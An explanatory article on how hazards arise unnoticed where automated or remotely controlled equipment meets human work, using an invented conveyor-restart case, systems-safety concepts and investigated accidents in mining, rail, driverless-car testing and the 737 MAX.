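# Finding hazards in unmonitored interactions between automated systems and human work

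## What is an unmonitored interaction between automated equipment and human work?

An unmonitored interaction is an effect that automated or remotely controlled equipment has on a person's work, or that the work has on the equipment, when no person, sensor or alarm is in place to detect it. The equipment may be a conveyor, a driverless truck, or software (including an AI system) whose output somebody is supposed to check. Such an interaction can injure people or make their work fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of safety analysis, describe a failure of the second kind on the car ferries of coastal Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, so the ferry's motion disabled the rental cars parked on board. No part of any car had broken, but nobody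 could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Engineers use hazard analysis to try to find conflicts like this before they happen. People who know a system write down what could go wrong with it, how, and what would prevent it. Methods differ in their starting point, which may be the parts of a machine, the steps of a job, or the commands that pass between people and equipment.

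### The basic terms

The harm itself is called an accident, or loss. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as losing something that the people with a stake in a system value and are not prepared to lose. This includes injury and death, but also damage to property or the environment and failure to achieve the purpose of the work. The stranded ferry passengers suffered a loss in this sense, though nobody was hurt.

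*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident when the conditions around it are bad enough. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, the release is the hazard whether the wind carries the gas over empty land or over a town, although people die only if it reaches the town. A glossary from VTT, the Finnish research centre, adds that designers can eliminate or control a hazard, so the wind is not one. A broken brake is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. This distinction matters because in many unmonitored interactions nothing breaks, and an analyst who lists only broken parts will find nothing to record in them.

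A safeguard is a device, rule or human check that people rely on to prevent or limit harm. A fence round a machine is a safeguard, and so is an instruction to lock off the machine's power before touching it.

Automation means that equipment carries out a sequence of actions without a person commanding each step. Nasarwanji's *Human centered design pilot project* places tasks on a line from work done entirely by a human to work done entirely by a machine, with most tasks somewhere in between. In remote operation, a person still gives commands, but from a place where they cannot see, hear or smell the equipment directly. Automation and remote operation are usually combined. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues' *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* sketches a remotely operated coal preparation plant in which software runs the pumps, valves and flows while an operator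 in a control room starts and stops equipment. The operator has camera feeds, sensor data and a radio or phone, but cannot feel a machine vibrate or smell it overheating, as a person on site can.

A human-dependent task relies on a person's action, presence or judgement to be completed safely. Examples include cleaning a chute, driving and reviewing a document.

### Why automation leaves people in the system

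Automation partly solves the problem by taking people away from machines. The white paper *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) predicts that more automation will improve safety and health in mining overall, but will also introduce new kinds of failure. People still have to go to the machines when they clog, wear out or drift out of adjustment.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this. It begins with earlier authors' observation that even highly automated electric power networks needed people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement. Bainbridge adds that a designer who sees operators as unreliable and tries to remove them still leaves them the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators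 do them.

Bainbridge was thinking of control-room operators, whose remaining tasks were to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. The argument also applies to field workers. In the coal plant that Hassall and colleagues sketched, their remaining work included manual cleaning, tracing faults, inspection, taking samples, driving loaders and bulldozers around the plant, and maintaining one machine while the rest kept running. *Software and Computers* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, divides the jobs that remain in automated manufacturing into programming, monitoring, maintenance and support, and describes safety problems as typically emerging where one subsystem meets another.

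Much of this work happens when the equipment is not in its normal state, such as when a conveyor has jammed. Automation can therefore reduce the time people spend near a machine without reducing the time they spend there on the more awkward tasks.

### Was the hazard identified, and would anything detect it?

People who say that a hazard is "covered" may mean that it has been identified in the written hazard analysis, or that some person or device would detect it in operation in time to act. A hazard can meet either condition without the other. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the two in how they write safety requirements. One requirement is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance from each other, and a separate one is that if they come closer, the violation must be detected and measures taken.

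| | Something in operation would detect it | Nothing in operation would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the written analysis** | Two aircraft fly too close together | A factory vehicle drives with its safety scanners off |
| **Not in the written analysis** | A forgotten tool jams a conveyor and trips its motor | Rental cars disable themselves on a ferry |

The aircraft need little comment: loss of separation is a hazard that aviation engineers write down, and air traffic controllers watch for it.

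The factory vehicle example comes from a master's thesis by Nathaniel Peper, which Leveson and Thomas retell. An aircraft manufacturer was introducing large automated ground vehicles that workers steered by handheld control. Scanners on the vehicle were supposed to stop it before it hit anyone. A team of eight reviewed the design and realised that workers might switch the scanners off if they malfunctioned and held up production, as workers elsewhere in the company had already done. The vehicle would still drive as usual, so neither the next driver nor anyone standing nearby would know that the scanners were off. The team identified the hazard by writing this down, but for people to detect it, the vehicle needed something like the warning lights or audible tone that the team went on to discuss.

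In the invented case of the forgotten tool, a mechanic leaves a spanner on a belt. It wedges in a roller, the motor strains, and an overload switch cuts the power and sounds an alarm. The designers fitted the switch for heavy loads of coal and did not consider spanners. The plant was lucky or had a good general-purpose safeguard, and the alarm log now records an event that somebody can add to the analysis.

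Both chances were missing with the rental cars. The account gives no sign that anyone at the rental company or the ferry operator had considered what the device would do on a boat. Nothing on board alerted people to it, so they found out at the dock.

This last combination, a hazard that is neither identified nor detectable, is the main concern here. If a hazard is in the analysis, someone can see that detection is missing and add it. If an alarm detects an unforeseen hazard, people can learn from the warning. Without either the analysis or the alarm, people first learn of the hazard from the accident or the failed job. The detection delay, which is the time between a hazardous interaction and the moment someone able to act learns of it, then lasts until the harm is done.

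A hazard is "unidentified" if it is missing from a particular written analysis, even if it is common knowledge elsewhere. For example, the National Academies' *Evolutionary and Revolutionary Technologies for Mining* (2002) warned that automated mining equipment can make unexpected movements, but an individual mine's analysis may still omit that hazard.

Having an alarm or telling a person to watch does not ensure that a hazard is detected. Participants in the coal-plant workshop run by Hassall and colleagues described operators who stop responding to an alarm because it has gone off ten times and never mattered. Bainbridge, drawing on earlier experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do this monitoring, and then asked who notices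 when the alarm system stops working. Detection can also stop suddenly without any change to the written analysis, as when a worker switches off a scanner.

### An invented example: the conveyor that restarts

The following case is invented, though nothing in it is exotic. A coal preparation plant crushes, sizes and washes raw coal. In this one, a conveyor carries coal away from a storage bin, and five elements matter:

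- a remote operator, who runs the plant from a distant control room
- the control software, which can also start and stop the conveyor by itself in a set sequence
- the conveyor, with its motor and a stop button beside the belt
- a field worker, who keeps the plant clean and running
- a supervisor, who issues permits for work on the equipment

Wet coal blocks the conveyor at a chute. A field worker presses the local stop but does not isolate the conveyor, which would mean disconnecting it from its energy supply and locking the switch so that nobody could start it until the lock came off. The local stop only halts the belt and leaves the motor ready to start again. In the control room, the screen changes to "stopped, available", meaning that the belt is still, has no fault and is free to start. The worker reaches in to dig out the coal. As the bin upstream fills, the software starts the belt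 to prevent an overflow, while the worker's arms are still in the chute.

Every component worked as specified. The button stopped the belt, the level sensor in the bin read correctly, the software followed its sequence, and the message on the screen was true.

| Moment | Remote operator | Control software | Conveyor | Field worker | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal blocks the chute | Sees "running"; no camera covers the chute | Status: running | Running, with a blockage | Sees the blockage | Knows of no work on this belt |
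| Worker presses the local stop | Sees "stopped, available" | Status: stopped, available; automatic start still enabled | Still, with power connected | Knows that the belt has stopped, and why | Has had no request for a permit |
| Worker reaches in | Sees no change | Has no input that registers a person | Still, with power connected and a person within reach | Takes the belt to be safe; cannot see the bin level | Does not know of the job |
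| Bin fills | Sees a high bin level and expects a routine start | Level signal triggers the start command | About to move | Does not know that a start is coming | Does not know of the job |
| Belt restarts | Sees "running" | Status: running | Moving | Finds out from the belt | Finds out afterwards |

No one ever knows both that a person is at the belt and that the belt is about to start. The worker knows only the first. The second appears on the operator's screen, where nothing looks unusual. Engineers use the term "process model" for a controller's understanding of the state of the system it controls, whether the controller is a person or a machine. The operator's process model is right about the belt but doesn't include the worker. The worker's only error is to assume that the stopped belt will stay stopped. Leveson and Thomas give similar cases from aircraft work, in which an employee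 leaves a component live because she believes that she or a colleague has already cut the power.

The hazard begins when the worker reaches into a conveyor that can start, before the belt moves. The accident happens only if the belt catches him. If he had finished and stepped back ten seconds earlier, the hazard would still have existed, but nobody would have known about it.

The worker should have isolated the power, which would have kept the belt still. But the plant relies on isolation as its safeguard, and the operator, the supervisor and the software received no signal that it was missing.

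Practitioners would recognise the event. In the workshop on the hypothetical coal plant, Hassall and colleagues recorded "Equipment started without request" as an unwanted event, with faulty coding and a control-room start without notice to the field among its causes. The participants thought a single death was the most likely outcome and rated the risk high. They were considering a generalised plant, so their entry doesn't measure how often such restarts happen, but it does show that people in the industry can name the danger when asked. Nobody has asked the people at the invented plant. Its written analysis has separate entries for maintenance on an isolated belt and for the automatic start when the bin fills, but none for a start while someone clears a blockage with only the local stop pressed.

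## How do these hazards arise without anyone noticing?

The people at the invented coal plant could have missed the restart without being careless. At least six mechanisms can hide this kind of interaction from competent people, and several can operate at the same time.

### Parts that work as specified can combine unsafely

Engineers use "failure" in a narrow sense. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) defines it as a component not doing, or being unable to do, what its requirements specify. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Leveson calls an accident caused by interactions between components, including people and software, a "component interaction accident". In such an accident, each component may be meeting its own requirements.

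Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the leg sensors produced false signals, as expected. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as a landing, so the program shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson and Thomas add that the program was not meant to be running at that point. Its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, which was sensible when considering the processor alone.

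These hazards arise in much the same way in other systems. Engineers write requirements for each part with certain conditions in mind and test the part against those requirements. Later, another part creates a condition they did not consider. Every part has passed its tests, so nobody has a fault to investigate. On the conveyor, "start the belt when the bin is full" is a good rule if nobody is at the chute, and a button that only halts the belt is good enough for a short pause. Together they put a person within reach of a belt that is about to move. Better components would not help, because a more reliable level sensor would still start the belt when the bin was full.

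### The screen can show the command instead of the equipment

Feedback is information about the actual state of the equipment or task that reaches whoever controls it. Designers sometimes have the control system record that it sent a command and display that record as if the equipment had carried the command out. In normal running the equipment does carry it out, so months can pass without giving anyone a reason to doubt the display. The display is wrong only when something fails, such as when a message is lost or a valve sticks, which is when the operator most needs to know the equipment's actual state.

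The screen was correct in the first version of the restart example. Suppose instead that the worker radios the control room before reaching in, and the operator clicks "inhibit automatic start". The screen immediately changes to "inhibited", but the network drops the message before it reaches the belt's controller. The operator tells the worker to go ahead. The belt can still start automatically, so the worker is in as much danger as before, even though both people were careful.

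Automatic controllers can also act on wrong feedback. The French Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* describes an ammonia leak that began when an electrical fault sent a false signal that a compressor had shut off. The signal caused a valve to close and a vessel to overfill.

Bainbridge describes a subtler version, in which automatic control hides a developing fault by compensating for it. If the conveyor's drive supplies more power as coal builds up, the belt speed on the operator's screen stays steady until the motor reaches its limit. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

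### A person and the software can disagree about the machine's mode

A machine that is off and one that is waiting to start can look the same from the outside, so a person who has usually found still machines to be off will assume this one is too. Then something out of sight, such as a timer or a filling bin, starts the machine. Leveson lists this mistake, called mode confusion, among the new types of human error that appear as people share control with automation. On the conveyor, the belt is "stopped" in both the worker's process model and the software's record, but the worker takes this to mean finished, while in the software it means available.

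Driverless mine trucks have a similar pair of modes. A stationary truck may be "suspended", which makes it safe to approach, or in "exception mode", from which it can drive off by itself, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a report by Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Two workers in Western Australia were unaware of the difference until their trucks moved as they were boarding.

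The same authors did a word search for automation in 91,957 US mining injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 cases. Some had nothing to do with automation, and none involved automated mining equipment. But in most of them, somebody had accidentally knocked a machine from manual to automatic or back, or had switched it deliberately without knowing which mode it was in. Some people broke arms or legs. The machines included automatic doors and conveyors, so these mix-ups don't require sophisticated machinery. A word search misses reports that use other words, so the 76 cases are weak evidence of how common the mix-ups are.

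### The task may be missing from the design

Designers plan for the work they can picture. For a conveyor, that is usually production, with nobody near the belt, and scheduled maintenance, with the power locked off. Clearing a blockage fits neither case. Safety researchers call the task as procedures describe it "work as imagined", and the task as people do it "work as done".

Automation adds tasks that are easy to leave out. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, in *Mining automation human-systems integration*, write that people frequently underestimate the importance of these new tasks, particularly of responding to situations that nobody anticipated. The ILO Encyclopaedia article on automated manufacturing puts the cause in a formula:

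I(H, T) = F[I(H, D), I(D, T)]

H stands for the operators, T for the technology, D for the designers and I for the interactions between them. How operators and technology interact therefore depends on how the designers have dealt with each. Nobody can quantify this relationship, but it fairly describes the source of the problem, because according to the article, designers usually work closely with the technology and seldom as closely with the operators.

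The French ministry's review suggests that the omissions matter. It covers 325 industrial accidents up to 2012 in which an automated control system, its human supervision or the lack of such a system played a part. Over half of those involving the control function happened outside normal operation, for instance during maintenance or a restart. This share alone doesn't give an hourly accident rate, but if plants spend most of their hours in normal operation, as seems likely, an hour outside it is much more dangerous.

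Even when a procedure covers the task, people may do it differently. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that operators almost never follow written instructions exactly. Researchers have found this repeatedly, even in nuclear power plants, and the departures look rational given the workload and the time available. At the invented plant, isolating the belt takes a permit and a walk to the switch room, whereas digging out the coal takes two minutes. Workers find that the local stop is enough, and they become surer of it each time they clear the coal without incident. An analyst who works from the written procedure will assume that the belt is always isolated.

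### Each team can assume that the other has dealt with it

Suppose different teams wrote the plant's entries for maintenance and for the automatic start. The maintenance team ignored the automatic start, because an isolated belt cannot move. The software team ignored people at the belt, because maintenance workers isolate it first. Each team relied on the other's work as its safeguard, and each entry is correct as long as workers isolate the belt. Neither team was responsible for asking what happens when somebody works on a belt that is not isolated.

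Engineers use the term "simultaneous operations" for two or more activities in the same place or system at the same time that can affect each other. Responsibility for the interaction is hard to assign because companies divide work by department or contract, and the interaction belongs to neither side. Dulac and colleagues argue that a decision can be reasonable in its own setting and still contribute to an accident in combination with others. They cite Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which the people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another. Asking each team to be more careful about its own work would not have led anyone to consider those decisions together.

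The two "teams" can also be a person and a computer. Bainbridge, drawing on earlier experiments, warns that the person has to know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise the two have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

### A person can count as a safeguard without being able to act

"Operator monitors the conveyor" is easy to write in a hazard analysis and requires no new equipment. For it to be true, some signal must reach the operator, who must notice it, understand it and act before the harm occurs. If the belt moves three seconds after the start command, the operator has only that long to see a routine message, realise that a person might be in the chute and press stop, with no camera showing the chute. One trial run would show that the operator cannot reliably do this in time.

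Bainbridge gives other reasons not to rely on a human monitor besides the half-hour limit on attention. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months watching an automatic process is no longer an experienced one. Yet people usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than average. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, whereas somebody who takes over in an emergency knows very little about its current state. Managers have tried to keep people alert by making them fill in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

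Bainbridge also saw a difficulty that no training would remove. Companies install computers because they make certain decisions faster than people can and take more into account. A person therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators also get less practice as automation improves, so she thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training.

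In the French accidents, errors by the people supervising the process were a more common direct cause than component failures, but the ministry traces these errors mainly to organisational causes. Leveson also argues that many accidents blamed on operators come from flaws in the environment in which they work. The term "monitoring error" can cover people who had no chance to notice a problem as well as those who missed it. When a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator in an Australian mine, its supervisor was looking for a fault on another bulldozer.

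### Changes after sign-off

A hazard analysis describes a plant as it was on one date. Dulac and colleagues criticise the usual accident models for treating systems as static, although all systems change, especially on their social side. Haight and Burgess-Limerick mention that upgrades can introduce software errors and that fewer operators are less likely to spot something abnormal. Poor control over changes to the road layout in the software contributed to one collision between a driverless truck and a water cart.

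Any of the six mechanisms can appear in this way, as these invented changes to the conveyor show.

| Change after sign-off | Effect at the conveyor | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A software update starts the belt at a lower bin level | The belt restarts before a worker has had time to finish | Parts that meet their specifications combine unsafely |
| A faster display no longer waits for the belt's reply | The operator sees "inhibited" on a belt that can start | The screen shows the command |
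| The supplier adds an energy-saving standby mode | A worker takes a belt in standby to be switched off | Person and software disagree about the mode |
| Managers cut the cleaning crew | The remaining workers stop isolating the belt to save time | The task as done is missing from the design |
| A contractor takes over cleaning | Plant and contractor each expect the other to arrange isolation | Neither team owns the interaction |
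| The remote operator gets a second plant to watch | Nobody is looking at this belt when it starts | A person counts as an untested safeguard |

The person who approves any of these may not see it as a safety decision. For example, a manager evaluating a faster display checks only whether it is faster.

### How many combinations are there to check?

The conveyor has only five elements, and each can be in several modes. Three for each would be a modest allowance.

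| Element | Three possible modes |
|---|---|
| Remote operator | Watching this belt; busy with other equipment; handing over to the next shift |
| Control software | Automatic start enabled; start on the operator's command only; start inhibited |
| Conveyor | Running; still, with power connected; isolated |
| Field worker | Elsewhere; beside the belt; reaching into the chute |
| Supervisor | Has issued no permit; has a permit in force; is closing a permit |

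Five elements make 10 pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2). With three modes per element, each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of modes, which gives 90 in all. For n elements with m modes each, the number is n(n − 1)/2 × m². A group could discuss all 90 in seven and a half hours, at five minutes each.

One of the 90 is "worker reaching into the chute, automatic start enabled", which seems to be the hazard in the invented case. But whether it is dangerous depends on the conveyor. If someone has isolated the belt, the start command does nothing, and a group that takes isolation for granted will mark the pair as safe. Leveson and Thomas write that part-by-part analysis assumes, among other things, that interactions can be examined in pairs and the results combined. That doesn't work here, because the danger depends on three elements together. There are 10 sets of three, each with 27 combinations of modes, so the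 group now has 270 combinations to discuss. This count still excludes timing, such as whether the worker reached in before or after the bin began to fill.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as more elements are considered together. A plant with 20 elements has 1,710 combinations of pairs and modes, and 30,780 for sets of three. Checking the sets of three at five minutes each would take 2,565 hours, more than a working year. Most of the combinations are harmless or impossible, but there are so many that analysts have to choose where to look, and a wrong assumption about what matters can hide a hazard that is simple to describe.

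### Could anyone have foreseen them?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents are impossible to foresee or prevent in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. He developed this theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Dulac and colleagues summarise it, interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unexpected ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand, and tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others. Perrow held that if such an accident would be catastrophic, people should not build the system. Adding safety devices makes the system more complex and may make it less safe. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that designers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant.

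Dulac and colleagues accept that these properties increase risk but reject the conclusion. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding duplicates and backups. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. This design rules out some of the combinations counted above, so no one has to check them.

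Designers also don't need to predict every route to an accident. Ships carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed all the ways a ship can sink. On the conveyor, a switch that cuts the motor's power whenever the chute hatch is open would protect the worker from the automatic start, a mistaken click in the control room, and causes that nobody has thought of. But somebody would still have to know that workers open the hatch to see that the switch is needed.

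Many supposedly unforeseeable interactions are ones that nobody looked for. Leveson and Thomas claim that analysts can find, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that used to be discovered only in operation. They are recommending their own method, so the claim needs independent testing, but several of the mechanisms lend it some support. If the design leaves out cleaning, or if two teams each leave the interaction to the other, the hazard goes unnoticed because no one looked for it, and it would have gone unnoticed even in a much simpler plant.

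Hindsight makes this reply look stronger than it is. After an accident, anyone can pick the fatal combination out of 30,780, but that doesn't prove analysts would have found it beforehand. Leveson concedes part of Perrow's case when she defines complexity as "intellectual unmanageability" and says it makes it hard for designers to consider every state a system could be in. Perrow is probably right that no search of a large system will find every dangerous interaction, but any particular one might still have been found. Before calling an accident unforeseeable, an investigator should find out whether anyone looked for the kind of interaction that caused it.

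## What do investigated accidents show?

Investigators can sometimes find out whether anyone looked for an interaction before it caused harm, because they can request design documents and recover data from the machines. In some accidents, investigators find no record of an earlier hazard analysis. In others, they find that engineers had recorded the hazard and named a person as the safeguard without checking that the person could do the job.

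### Two accidents in mines

On a night shift at an open-pit mine in Western Australia, a control room operator sent one of the driverless trucks hauling waste rock round a loop to position it under an excavator. To reach the loop, the truck had to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but that nobody had signposted or marked on the ground. A water cart, which wets the roads, was coming the other way. Its driver realised too late where the truck was going, and the collision badly damaged the truck and caused the driver minor injuries. WorkSafe WA's bulletin, *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, gives no date. A shorter summary from the regulator, cited in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, carries the date 16 August 2014, but Hassall and colleagues put the collision in 2015.

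The truck was supposed to follow its assigned route and brake for obstacles. It detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The cart's driver was supposed to water the roads while keeping clear of the trucks, and had a screen for monitoring the truck's path. WorkSafe WA says only that the driver was "not fully aware" of the path, which doesn't explain why the screen didn't help. Other incidents in the same white paper suggest some reasons. One driver could not see a truck's path on the screen and was zooming out as he reached the intersection. Another misread a truck's position on the map. A third was looking at the screen between the front seats, and so not at the road, when the vehicle's safety boundary crossed a truck's lane.

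WorkSafe WA calls the mine's process for managing changes to roads in the control system inadequate. Somebody could release a new turn to the trucks without anyone telling the drivers. WorkSafe WA does not mention an earlier hazard analysis.

In June 2017, a continuous miner, a machine that cuts coal from the face, killed its 32-year-old operator at the Gateway Eagle coal mine in West Virginia. *Fatality #8*, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) report, is unusually informative because investigators recovered the machine's data. The operator controlled the machine with a handheld transmitter and wore a device that its proximity detection system sensed. If he came near, lights flashed and the device beeped. If he came nearer still, the system stopped the machine from driving. The system was overridden when he walked along the machine's right side, moving it to its next cut,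 and the cutter head pinned him against the coal.

The override was a switch on the transmitter that turned off the protection. Under federal rules, operators may use it only to move a disabled machine out of an unsafe place for repair, and a light or sound must show that it is on. The manufacturer had set up this machine and three others at the mine so that the warnings stopped when the override was on, leaving no sign that the protection was off.

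Operators had used the override 87 times that shift, for a total of 57 minutes, and about 1,000 times in the week before, for almost 15 hours. Each use lasted less than a minute on average, which is consistent with what three machine operators told MSHA, that people used the override to save time when moving the machines. The three also said that management knew, but four foremen and a chief electrician said they did not know. MSHA concluded from the amount of use that management had reason to know, but those figures came from the machine's data, which the manufacturers' representatives recovered two days after the death.

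Testing had not revealed the problem either. When investigators tried the proximity system, it stopped the machine before it could touch anyone. The system worked whenever it was on, so testing could not show how much of the shift it was switched off.

MSHA does not mention an earlier hazard analysis here either, but the danger was already documented. The mine's approved roof control plan forbade anyone to be alongside the machine while it moved between cuts, and the manufacturer's manual warned operators never to use the override in normal operation. Both documents described the work as imagined, but in the work as done, operators regularly broke the two rules together, and the mine had no other protection for someone who did.

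### When the safeguard was a person

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), gives the fullest account of what an earlier analysis contained. On this Welsh railway, which has no trackside signals, a computer sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limit. The driver sees both in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces them. Late on 19 October 2017, the computer restarted itself, as it did ten to twelve times a year. The restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory. A second computer should have sent them again but did not, probably because its database was corrupt.

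Four trains ran without the speed limits the next morning. The fourth went at about 80 km/h through a stretch where the limit was 30 km/h to give people at a level crossing time to see a train coming. At that speed, someone who should have had 40 seconds' warning would have had 15. Nobody was harmed.

To catch such an error, the signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list after every restart, before letting trains run. That night the screen showed all the limits in place, in green, and the button for resuming service became available. But the screen was still showing data from before the restart. The same software sent the limits and updated the screen, so its failure prevented both.

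Railway engineers grade safety functions from 1 to 4, and the whole system had to meet level 4, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The second computer met only level 2, so its designers added the signallers' check to make up the difference. A second check is valuable if it fails independently of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the upload fails in one restart in 1,000 and the screen is wrong equally often. If the faults are independent, both occur in one restart in a million. If the same fault causes both, they occur together in one restart in 1,000, and the check does not protect against it.

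The designers' hazard log included a failure to load or display the right limits, and it required the screen to always match the data in the computer that controlled the trains. However, nothing required the limits and the screen data to travel by separate routes. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and colleagues in Spain wrote the software, and RAIB thinks the team in Spain probably did not know that the separation mattered. RAIB could not establish why the hazard analysis had missed the shared software.

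There were signs of the fault. An error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The green markers on the signallers' screen would have come back all at once instead of one by one as usual, but nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. The fault went undetected for about eleven hours. Three drivers reported nothing, and it was found only because the fourth reported a fault on his display.

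The same supplier had removed this hazard from a French high-speed line almost by accident. On that line, staff in another building would have had to check the limits after each restart, so the supplier stored them in memory that a restart does not erase. It did not think the change necessary in Wales, because the signallers were already checking the limits there, so the hazard remained.

Uber relied on a person in a similar way when it tested automated cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the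 woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, Uber's design prevented emergency braking and left the response to the operator. Uber had also deactivated the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact.

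The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works, and found that Uber had not done enough to recognise or counter it. The crash happened 19 minutes into the automated drive, within the half hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit of effective attention, so short shifts alone would not have solved the problem. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures as a contributing factor, but did not say in its statement of probable cause whether any written analysis had considered an inattentive operator. After the crash, Uber made the factory-fitted warning and braking available during automated driving, so the missing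 safeguard was practical.

Boeing had analysed the hazard that led to the two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor set it off repeatedly, and the pilots had to recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it. According to the NTSB's safety recommendation report of September 2019, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing had rated unintended activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly.

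Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would react with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controls, not the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in practice. That fault also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews of the two flights faced all of this at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and the alert that should have shown when they disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

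In all five accidents, a machine contained information that could have helped, but the information either did not reach the person who needed it or reached them in a form they could not use.

| Accident | Information in the equipment | Person who needed it | Earlier written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water cart, Western Australia | The truck's new route | Water cart driver | None mentioned |
| Gateway Eagle | About 1,000 overrides in a week | Mine managers | None mentioned; written rules forbade the practice |
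| Cambrian line | An error message in an empty room | Signallers | Identified the hazard; relied on the signallers |
| Tempe | An object ahead, tracked for 5.6 seconds | Test operator | Procedures inadequate; contents not stated |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two sensors that disagreed | Pilots | Identified the hazard; relied on the pilots |

### When a stopped machine moves again

In driverless mining, the return of a wireless network can restart machines, much as a full bin restarts the invented conveyor. WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021) describes how two trucks in Western Australia moved as workers were boarding them. The workers had gone out because a communications trailer had failed, and the trucks had stopped, as designed, when they lost contact. The system also kept trucks away from light vehicles by projecting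 a virtual safety bubble around each light vehicle. When people deactivated the light vehicles nearby, the bubbles disappeared and the trucks resumed operating. One worker was already entering a cab and managed to brake. The other heard the horn and stepped aside.

The trucks could not detect a person about to board. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the workers did not observe them. The regulator suggested that earlier network problems might have made the workers less alert to the danger.

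The trade journal Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* describes a similar event at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. When the network failed, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The operator was on the way back when the network returned and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator. At another Australian mine, in February 2019, a driverless truck regained its connection and reversed into a parked truck. Nobody was in either truck. Three events are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason for anyone analysing a driverless fleet to ask what each truck will do when the network returns and where people will be by then.

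A place that is safe at first can also become unsafe. In the 2019 Australian collision between a semi-autonomous bulldozer and an excavator, a trainee was supervising three of the bulldozers from a remote station. Each bulldozer worked back and forth in its own slot and could make twelve passes before the operator had to reconnect to it. A rule barred manned machines from active slots, but it depended on each operator knowing where the other's machines were. The excavator operator was clearing loose material along the back of the area and gradually moved behind a slot in use. According to *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator*, from the New South Wales regulator, NSW Resources, piled material limited the view of the bulldozers, and the two operators' communication had not established where all of them were working.

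### How much danger does automation remove?

Accident reports leave out people who would have been hurt if they had been there. At one Western Australian mine, lightning struck a driverless truck with nobody inside, and an exploding tyre damaged its deck and cab. Another driverless truck, also with nobody inside, slid on a ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab.

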